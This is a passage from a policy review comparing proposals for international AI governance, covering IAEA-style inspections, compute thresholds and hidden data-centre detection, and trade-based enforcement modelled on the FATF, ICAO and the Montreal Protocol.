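Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements: the IAEA's system, the OPCW's, the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that an AI agreement would need robust verification, and their main cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to it while running Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. The programme began in 1973 and came to light only after a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

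The contrast supports inspections but does not show that they would have caught Biopreparat. When the United States rejected a verification plan for the convention in 2001, its ambassador objected that a country that cheated could still hide significant work at undeclared sites. IAEA inspectors missed such sites in Iran, and confirmed the violations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002.

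Wasil and colleagues also found that agreements attract members with benefits, such as help with peaceful chemistry, and give technologically advanced states extra influence. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The researchers suggest that an AI agency might reserve seats for the leading AI powers. They advise governments to decide early which enforcement actions the agency could take by itself.

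In a follow-up article, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) defends verification even where enforcement is uncertain, because governments need trustworthy information in a crisis. Wasil has in mind a suggestion by Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, that a single international laboratory on a metaphorical island do all research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Inspectors would look for forbidden projects elsewhere.

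Wasil does not expect such an arrangement to last forever, since compliance with treaties changes as governments and their interests change. It might give the laboratory 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build such systems safely. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but supporters hope an imperfect agreement would buy that kind of time.

### When facts are enough

These writers differ over design but agree that if states trust an agency's facts, they can act on them, feel reassured about their rivals and gain time to solve problems, even if the agency never punishes anyone. In the compliance condition, the agency mainly raises d, the chance of detection. A trusted finding may also raise f, the chance that others act, because a violator cannot as easily dismiss it as a rival's propaganda.

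Reassurance can change a state's choice without any threat. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous AI project or race ahead. In invented values, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2, because it gains a lead but has to live with a dangerous technology, and its rival gets 0.

Let p be the chance, as one state sees it, that the other is holding back. The expected values are:

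- holding back: 3p
- racing: 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better when 3p > p + 1, or when p, the probability that the other state holds back, exceeds one half. Without inspections, each state might put p at 0.4 and race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If inspectors raise p to 0.8, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing only 1.8, so both states hold back without being threatened.

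But if racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the expected value of racing becomes 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always greater than 3p, the expected value of holding back. Even perfect inspections would then not produce restraint without penalties or some other inducement. An agency without enforcement can therefore help states that would hold back if they trusted their rivals, but not states that prefer winning to mutual restraint.

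Brundage's examples probably belong to the first case, since no government gains much from an AI that nobody controls. A decisive military or economic lead looks more like the second case. The same AI project could involve both, and two governments might disagree about which one they faced.

### If the inspected state ends inspections

Some reassurance also has to remain after inspectors leave. Russia halted on-site inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems, but that compliance became harder to check. Some reassurance remained, partly because each side could still watch the other by satellite. The IAEA has also lost access in Iran. Grossi said in September 2026 that it had withdrawn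 its inspectors and had made only one on-site check there in more than six months, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

An end to inspections is an ambiguous warning. President Vladimir Putin cited Western support for Ukraine as a reason for suspending New START. A state may have such a motive without planning to cheat, but its rivals cannot be sure. If their estimate of p falls below one half, they may start racing even though nobody has broken the underlying limits.

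The warning is useful only if it leaves other states enough time to respond. Nuclear experts call the period between deciding to build a weapon and having one the breakout time. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at about a year, which would leave time for negotiation, sanctions or other action. With that much time, past inspections remain useful because they show how far the state was from a weapon when the inspectors left.

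Brundage thinks breakout times for AI could be months, but might be hours or even seconds for some changes. A state that expelled inspectors to train a new frontier model would probably need months, but one that wanted to misuse a model it already had might need almost no time. Inspections that a state can end therefore protect much better against a state training a new frontier model than against it misusing an existing one.

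Collecting evidence outside the inspected state can reduce this weakness. Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips that could begin with reports from just six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. A government that expelled inspectors could not erase foreign suppliers' records of what they had sold it. Rivals could still use those records to estimate its computing power, although the records would miss smuggled and domestically made chips and would not show how any of the chips were being used.

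## The case that the nuclear model does not fit AI

Suppliers' records are useful to inspectors only if governments can control AI through its hardware. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" doubt that they can, and some also doubt that the leading powers would ever admit inspectors. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. But they think the safeguards work because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose traces are so distinctive that a routine inspection can expose secret work. AI is essentially software, which they consider "difficult, if not impossible, to contain".

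In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such ingredient. They add that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

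Both pairs of critics would rather borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale, and from the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly updates its radio rules. Afina and Lewis also wanted a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and the UN has since created one for AI. These models need less intrusive inspection, but they still face the problem of state consent. A drug regulator can keep a product off its own market, but it has no authority over what a foreign government develops for its own use.

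In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even where the two differ. Researchers can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI if they can explain why it would fail.

### A technology with too many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn regard the bomb as the atom's most important geopolitical use. AI has uses in almost every industry, and many of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons. A rule against dangerous AI would have to single out a few uses among many. Broad restrictions would also be expensive. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) warns that if national economies depend on the same chips as advanced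 AI, a regime that restricts those chips may be impossible to build.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses either, and that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where that line was. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so governments had to negotiate a limit.

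Supporters of AI inspections want to negotiate a similar limit that applies only to the largest training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of calculations in a training run as a rough measure of danger, so inspectors could enforce the limit without judging what each model is for. But supporters disagree about where to set the limit. Among the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, and the most permissive would ban those above 10^27, a threshold a thousand times higher.

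Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that inspectors will find violations more easily under a ban on everything above a fixed amount of computing power than under a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable uses. Because AI has many uses, such a ban also stops harmless projects, so states give up more by agreeing to it, even where compliance can be verified.

### Software that anyone can copy

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and companies often profit from distributing their models widely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of weights. Once a developer releases the weights, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without the enormous computing power needed to train it.

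Sastry and colleagues, like Belfield, nevertheless think the nuclear comparison works for training, with chips in place of centrifuges. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, and very few companies can make the best ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

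Horowitz and Kahn answer that this concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Their objection is about how long control of hardware can last, so Sastry and colleagues may still be right about the years before it weakens. Controlling hardware cannot prevent the copying of models whose weights are already public.

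### Private companies in the lead

When governments built the nuclear regime in the 1950s, they held most of the dangerous technology themselves. Companies now lead AI development, and a treaty would bind them only through national law.

This difference may make inspections easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect less political resistance to monitoring companies than to monitoring governments. A government might welcome an outside inspector who could assure its rivals that its companies were obeying the rules. Companies already disclose some information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reports that publishing "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks, has become common among leading developers since 2019. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could persuade them to publish more.

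The advantage may not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to become more involved as AI's military importance grows, and call it "dangerous, perhaps even naive" to design a regime on the assumption that they won't. Inspectors may be refused entry to military data centres even if they can enter commercial ones.

### Inspecting the strongest states

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the IAEA conducts in other states. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because they have most of the computing power.

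Inspections could also make some weapons less valuable to their owners. Counting a store of explosives leaves it intact, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival learns how it works.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then looked for a major power that had accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which it had no ready substitute. They found no clear example in a list of arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century. They argue that the apparent exceptions fit the pattern:

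- **Biological weapons.** The major powers renounced them in the 1970s, but nuclear weapons were a better substitute. British analysts had concluded that germ warfare would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".
- **Nuclear weapons in space.** The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned their deployment but not their development, at a time when few people thought weapons in space would be effective.
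- **Missile defence.** The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited systems that did not yet work well enough to change the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once the technology looked more viable.

The START treaties brought inspectors to American and Russian nuclear bases, but by then each country could retaliate after any attack, so additional warheads were worth little. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the best counterexample, since all five permanent members of the Security Council accept its inspections. But all five also have nuclear weapons, which could substitute for chemical ones.

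The pattern is a serious warning, but few technologies are both powerful and irreplaceable, so it has had few real tests. The technologies in the record were also ones that states expected to control. A government might be more willing to give up an AI system that could escape its control than a reliable weapon. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb's spread. By that reasoning, the United States and China would first need a shared view of which AI developments threaten them both. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not rule out verified limits, though they also consider an international monopoly on the technology.

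### What outsiders can see

It is easier to investigate whether inspectors could catch a violation than to predict whether a government will accept them, which is hard to know in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of catching violations into checking that states use their declared computing power as they claim and checking that they have no undeclared computing power. Outsiders can do part of the second check without the state's permission.

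They can begin with chip sales records, which Belfield's registry would also use. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect even secret government programmes to have bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify many of the other owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

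Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI located data centres containing 15 percent of the chips in a separate project limited to large and visible sites. Satellite images can help locate sites without the state's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 10,000 H100s consumes about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to identify. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

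One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and nobody had deliberately hidden the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips could stay hidden if their operators actively concealed them, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

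Electricity records can narrow the search if power companies share them. But a constant demand of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and a state could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It also reports that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, computing that needs 10 megawatts today will need about one megawatt in five years.

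Spies and whistleblowers can find sites that look ordinary from above. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to start, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Smaller sites employ fewer people who could expose them. Even the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed tens of thousands, was not exposed for sixteen years.

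The training limit determines whether these methods are good enough. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three proposed limits, assuming each H100 completes 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 calculations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
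| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Satellites that reliably found sites with 10,000 or more H100s would be a good way to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a smaller site would take more than eight years to reach it. They would be much less useful for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 H100s could pass in a month. The critics and the supporters of inspections could therefore both be right if they have different limits in mind.

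### What requires access

Evidence gathered from outside a data centre may show that it exists, but reveals little about what its chips are computing. Inspectors would need an inventory of the chips, records of training runs, and access to the models for testing. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer had trained or was using.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check these records. Inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much computing a site had done, then compare the total with the declared work. They could also rerun part of a training job on secure computers to see whether it produced the same result. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data sent between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside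 world instead of each chip, but does not address hidden data centres.

Much of this technology does not yet exist or has had little testing. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a rival must understand a monitoring device well enough to trust it, but the same knowledge could help the rival interfere with it.

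Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites. If monitoring left doubts, inspectors could have the power switched off and check that it stayed off. But the paper's analysis covers only technical feasibility, not disputes over sovereignty, so it assumes the state allows the shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a state's refusal of access as a likely sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do.

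### How the IAEA combines its evidence

Roughly once a year, IAEA analysts review each state's whole nuclear programme in a state-level evaluation. They compare what the government reports with what inspectors find and with information from other sources, such as news reports and trade data. This makes a false declaration harder to maintain, because it must agree with evidence the government does not control.

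Krawec examined 24 tools from these evaluations and looked for AI equivalents. Three that she discusses in detail become less feasible as they require more cooperation:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Whose cooperation it needs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public record of models, chip shipments and incidents | Nobody's | High |
| Voluntary reports | Extra disclosures on computing use, audits and misuse | Developers' | Medium |
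| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of hardware in each data centre | Developers', under an authority that can compel them | Low |

The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the additions. An independent research group could build a similar database for AI without asking any government, though it would have gaps. An inventory would be more valuable because inspectors could compare it with sales records and electricity use. But an inventory needs an authority with powers that no AI body has.

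Krawec's ratings are one specialist's judgment, and better data cannot remove one limit of the method. Nuclear analysts can check whether material is missing, but chips could all be accounted for while some were being used to train a forbidden model.

### Breakout time for AI

Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Breakout time, as Sastry and colleagues more narrowly define it, is the minimum time a state needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

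A limit on the number of calculations used to train a model is the closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity, but no physical law determines what the limit should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed limit outdated, and suggest that experts lower it when a new model matches an older one's performance with fewer calculations.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a model of breakout time for AI. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumes, its speed has two parts:

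speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the leader's ideas help close each month, about 11 percent in Gan's example. These ideas initially account for 81 percent of the follower's progress, but they help less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example, both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months and their research capacity doubles every year. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. Suppose inspectors need three months to find a violation and governments need four more to respond. That seven-month process would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow two years later.

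Gan also compares the cost of monitoring with each country's gains from cooperating. In the model, the agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. These figures illustrate the model and do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

Closer rivals have even less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly worry that limits on AI could keep competitors close together and make cheating more tempting.

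A nuclear agreement can slow the enrichment of uranium for weapons by limiting centrifuges and uranium stocks. An AI agreement could limit the number of chips and the training runs, but limiting chips would cost more because ordinary customers use the same ones.

### Cheaper training and open models

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as computing needs fall, the search for hidden sites will fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known data centres does. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement halves every year, it would need 12,500 after three years. After four it would need 6,250, too few for satellites to detect reliably. More countries and companies could then afford to break the rule, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites among more suspects. Training on ordinary graphics chips would make the search harder still.

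Tracking chips from the factory would leave a state with fewer unregistered chips to hide, but it would do little about chips sold before tracking began. An earlier agreement would mean fewer of these to find.

Open-weight models create a different problem, because punishing a developer for publishing a forbidden model would not recover the copies. An agency could easily detect the publication, since it is a public act, so d in the compliance condition would be close to one. But the new owners of the copies could modify them with much less computing power than the original training required. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit using more than 10^23 calculations to train an existing model further. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s in a shipping container could reach that limit in about a month.

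Horowitz and Kahn add that open models may soon be good enough for most business, criminal and core military purposes. States would then have less reason to collect the large stocks of chips that inspectors can find. Inspections might still delay the most capable new models, but they could not prevent access to older capabilities.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and "red teams" that try to defeat the monitoring. A useful trial would have to include deliberate cheating and be able to prove either side wrong.

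A volunteer government could keep the locations of its data centres secret, disguise some of them, and ask independent teams to find them. The teams would start with satellite images and sales records, then receive electricity data, and finally visit suspicious buildings. The organisers would record how many sites each step revealed, how many ordinary buildings the teams wrongly suspected, and how long the search took. They would need a fairly large number of disguised sites, because even if the teams found ten out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Finding thirty out of thirty would lower that upper limit to below 10 percent.

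In a separate test inside a known data centre, the operator would hide a forbidden training run among declared work, and inspectors would try to find it. Meanwhile, another team would try to steal the operator's secrets through the monitoring equipment.

If the teams regularly found disguised sites of 10,000 H100s faster than a state could break out, Afina and Lewis would be wrong to dismiss IAEA-style verification for the largest training runs. If the teams missed most of the sites, supporters of such verification would have to abandon limits as low as 10^25 calculations or find better methods.

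This trial would not test Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument about the great powers, because a volunteer has already consented. To test it, the United States and China would have to inspect each other's data centres on equal terms. They could start with one commercial site in each country, but only access to a military site would show whether either country would accept limits on a technology it considered irreplaceable.

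## The case for enforcing rules through trade and access to chips

No outside body can force the United States or China to open a military data centre, but every government controls what its own companies may buy and sell abroad. Supporters of trade enforcement would use that control to limit access to chips, models and markets to states that accept the rules. This approach is called conditional access. A state could still turn inspectors away, but it would have to do without what the members sell.

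### How jurisdictional certification would work

The most detailed plan comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies. A certificate would mean that a state regulates its AI industry to an agreed minimum standard, and members would restrict trade with any state that lacked one. This jurisdictional certification would cover only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder.

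The IAIO would write the standards with national regulators and companies. In one version, every state would have to license:

- models trained with more than, say, 10^24 calculations, whose developers would describe the training method, data and hardware to their regulator in advance
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing, which would have to show that their systems are secure and that they had followed earlier rules
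- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers

The suggested limit on computing power for models was already low in 2023, since GPT-4 had used about twenty times as much. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the limit as algorithms improve.

The IAIO's auditors would then check whether a state had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. The state's own regulator would normally still inspect companies. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because international inspectors at the leading companies would probably learn technical secrets, and some might pass them on. States too small to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

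This arrangement leaves the auditors dependent on the national regulator's honesty. A government could pass excellent laws and then enforce them weakly against its most important AI company.

Trager and colleagues do not detail a procedure for withdrawing a certificate, but the organisations on which they model their proposal suggest two. Members could decide jointly after a warning and a deadline, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. Or each member could make its own assessment and close its own market, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does. A joint decision carries more authority, but a violator's allies may be able to block it. A national decision is faster but easier to dismiss as politically motivated.

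Members would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through a state without a certificate. They would also stop exporting advanced chips, models and other inputs to such states. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" policy, under which one member does not sell what another has refused to sell. A similar group for AI could adopt the same policy.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each government hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule, every member would already have the penalty in its domestic law, so sparing a violator would take political effort. That raises f, the chance that others act, in the compliance condition. However, if one or two large markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement might not survive.

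Auditors still need a state's consent, but a state seeking a certificate has to show that it kept its promises, whereas the IAEA has to show that a state broke them. A state that refuses the audit doesn't get a certificate.

The import ban would be much harder to apply than the export ban, because customs officers can find a crate of chips but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control systems would have to develop further.

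World trade law is a smaller obstacle. It allows governments to restrict trade to protect life and health, or their essential security interests, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A World Trade Organization panel would weigh the importance of the ban's goal, how much the ban contributes to it, how much trade it restricts and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks.

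### Chips for Peace and shared benefits

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar plan built around the countries that make the chips. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Under the plan, they would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the other two commitments. Most states could join if they accepted all three commitments. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

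Belfield's proposed chip agreement follows the same logic. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three for many of the steps in making an AI chip.

The benefits are meant to compensate states for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for local expertise, and cash. He would let the recipients choose, and would involve them in drafting the agreement from the start, partly because some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's equivalent programmes fell short. He also expects competition from China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions.

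A generous benefit can weaken the agreement if the recipient can keep it after leaving. O'Keefe worries about a state that collects chips and model weights and then defects. Access to a model over the internet is safer for the supplier, which can end it at any time, but this makes it less attractive to a government that fears dependence and wants hardware on its own soil. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) recommends promoting AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. Any benefit that gives the supplier more leverage also makes the recipient less independent.

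### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how much pressure a club of countries can apply without any formal penalty. The G7 created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those that have not.

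Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) describes how a country joins and leaves the grey list. If a country makes too little progress after a review, a regional group drafts an action plan with it. The government commits to a deadline, joins the list and reports regularly. Once the country has completed the plan, assessors visit to see whether the reforms will last, and the FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove it. On 30 October 2026 they removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

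The grey list works without banning any transactions, because checking customers from a listed country costs banks more and some banks prefer to drop them. Early studies disagreed about the size of the effect, and some found little or none. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Using a statistical method that selects which other possible causes to control for from a long list, they estimated that listing cut capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP.

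Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that means $325 million to $650 million a quarter, against $1.9 billion on the older estimate. Part of the gap arises because they tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, leaving out what banks had already done during the evaluation, so their figure probably understates the total pressure. They also found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list.

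Countries do respond to pressure from the FATF. By October 2024 it had publicly named 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012.

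It is less clear that criminals launder less money. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure that, and Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to assess. An AI certificate could likewise lead to many new regulators and statutes without making any model safer.

The lists have also had the least effect on the countries that pose the greatest danger. Iran and North Korea were the only two countries on the black list in February 2021, and both were still on it in October 2026, along with Myanmar. A state already under heavy sanctions has little foreign banking left to lose.

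Powerful friends can also help a country avoid penalties. The FATF did not need Russia's consent to blacklist it, but it did need the agreement of other members. Ukraine has been asking for the listing since April 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024) reports that the members suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but could not agree to blacklist it. UNN's *FATF refuses to blacklist Russia at Ukraine's request* reports that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed the listing.

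### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines and airports. It publishes the results but cannot ground a plane. Penalties are left to national regulators, which can impose them without waiting for a vote.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments of how well countries oversee their airlines and puts each country into one of two categories. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country falls into Category 2 if its authorities do not oversee airlines to ICAO standards, for example because it lacks the necessary laws. Costa Rica dropped into Category 2 in 2019, after 23 years in Category 1. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, according to the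 Flight Safety Foundation. The penalty is mild and narrowly targeted, and the airlines it affects have a strong reason to press their government for reform.

Governments that fail an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

ICAO's safety audits have had respectable but incomplete results. In 2025, after about 25 years of audits, the average country scored 69 percent for safety oversight, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. One of the worst weaknesses was in fixing known problems. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training must account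 for much of the improvement, so it is weak evidence that the audits work.

Aviation rules are easier to enforce than AI rules for two reasons. An aircraft has to land, so the receiving country can easily refuse it, while a model can be downloaded across a border. The great powers also want much the same thing from aviation. China, for example, accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards, and so helps enforce the same rules as its rivals. Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests differ more on AI regulation.

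### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a trade ban with funding. Members agreed to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. They also extended the import ban to some products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the limits anyway.

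The threat did not persuade China and India to join. Both expected to need many refrigerators and objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals already had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund to cover the cost of switching, with up to $240 million for its first three years, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state now belongs, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

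The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the precedents here, though nobody knows how much of that success came from its trade ban. The ban and the funding arrived at almost the same time, and because every country joined, members never had to maintain a long embargo against a major economy. CFCs were also easier to give up, because chemical companies were developing substitutes that let countries keep their refrigerators. A state that gives up an AI system may have no substitute for it.

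Enforcing the Montreal Protocol was also easier because violations can be detected in the air, which is not true of illegal AI training runs. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan, which required no permission to enter Chinese factories, traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

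### Deciding whether to join

All these schemes depend on what a state would lose by staying out. Suppose access to members' chips, models and markets is worth V to a state each year, and members also get aid worth T. By joining, the state gives up an advantage A, which includes the freedom to develop AI without limits and the money it saves by not regulating. If it stays out, it can replace a share q of V through other suppliers, including smugglers.

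- Joining is worth V + T.
- Staying out is worth A + qV.

With invented values of 100 for V, 10 for T and 50 for A, the choice depends on q:

| Share the state can replace (q) | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 110 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 110 | 110 | Either |
| 0.8 | 110 | 130 | No |

If the members control the whole supply, joining is worth more than twice as much to a state as staying out. If a second large supplier stays outside the agreement, sells to anyone, and can replace 40 percent of what the members offer, joining is still worth more, but by a smaller margin. If that supplier can replace 80 percent, the state stays out unless the members raise their aid from 10 to more than 30.

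The members' problem can get worse as states stay out. A state that values its freedom at 80 instead of 50 will stay out once q passes 0.3. Its purchases then help the second supplier improve, which raises q for everybody else, and states that were content to join when q was 0.4 may then face a q of 0.7. An export ban can start this process by giving the second supplier customers who can't buy elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol seems to have had the opposite effect, because each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with.

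The second supplier has the least reason to join. If it can replace 80 percent of V from its own factories and values its freedom at 100, staying out is worth 180 to it, against 110 for joining. The members would have to multiply their aid by eight to make it indifferent. It might still join because it feared the technology itself, but then the trade penalty would not have persuaded it.

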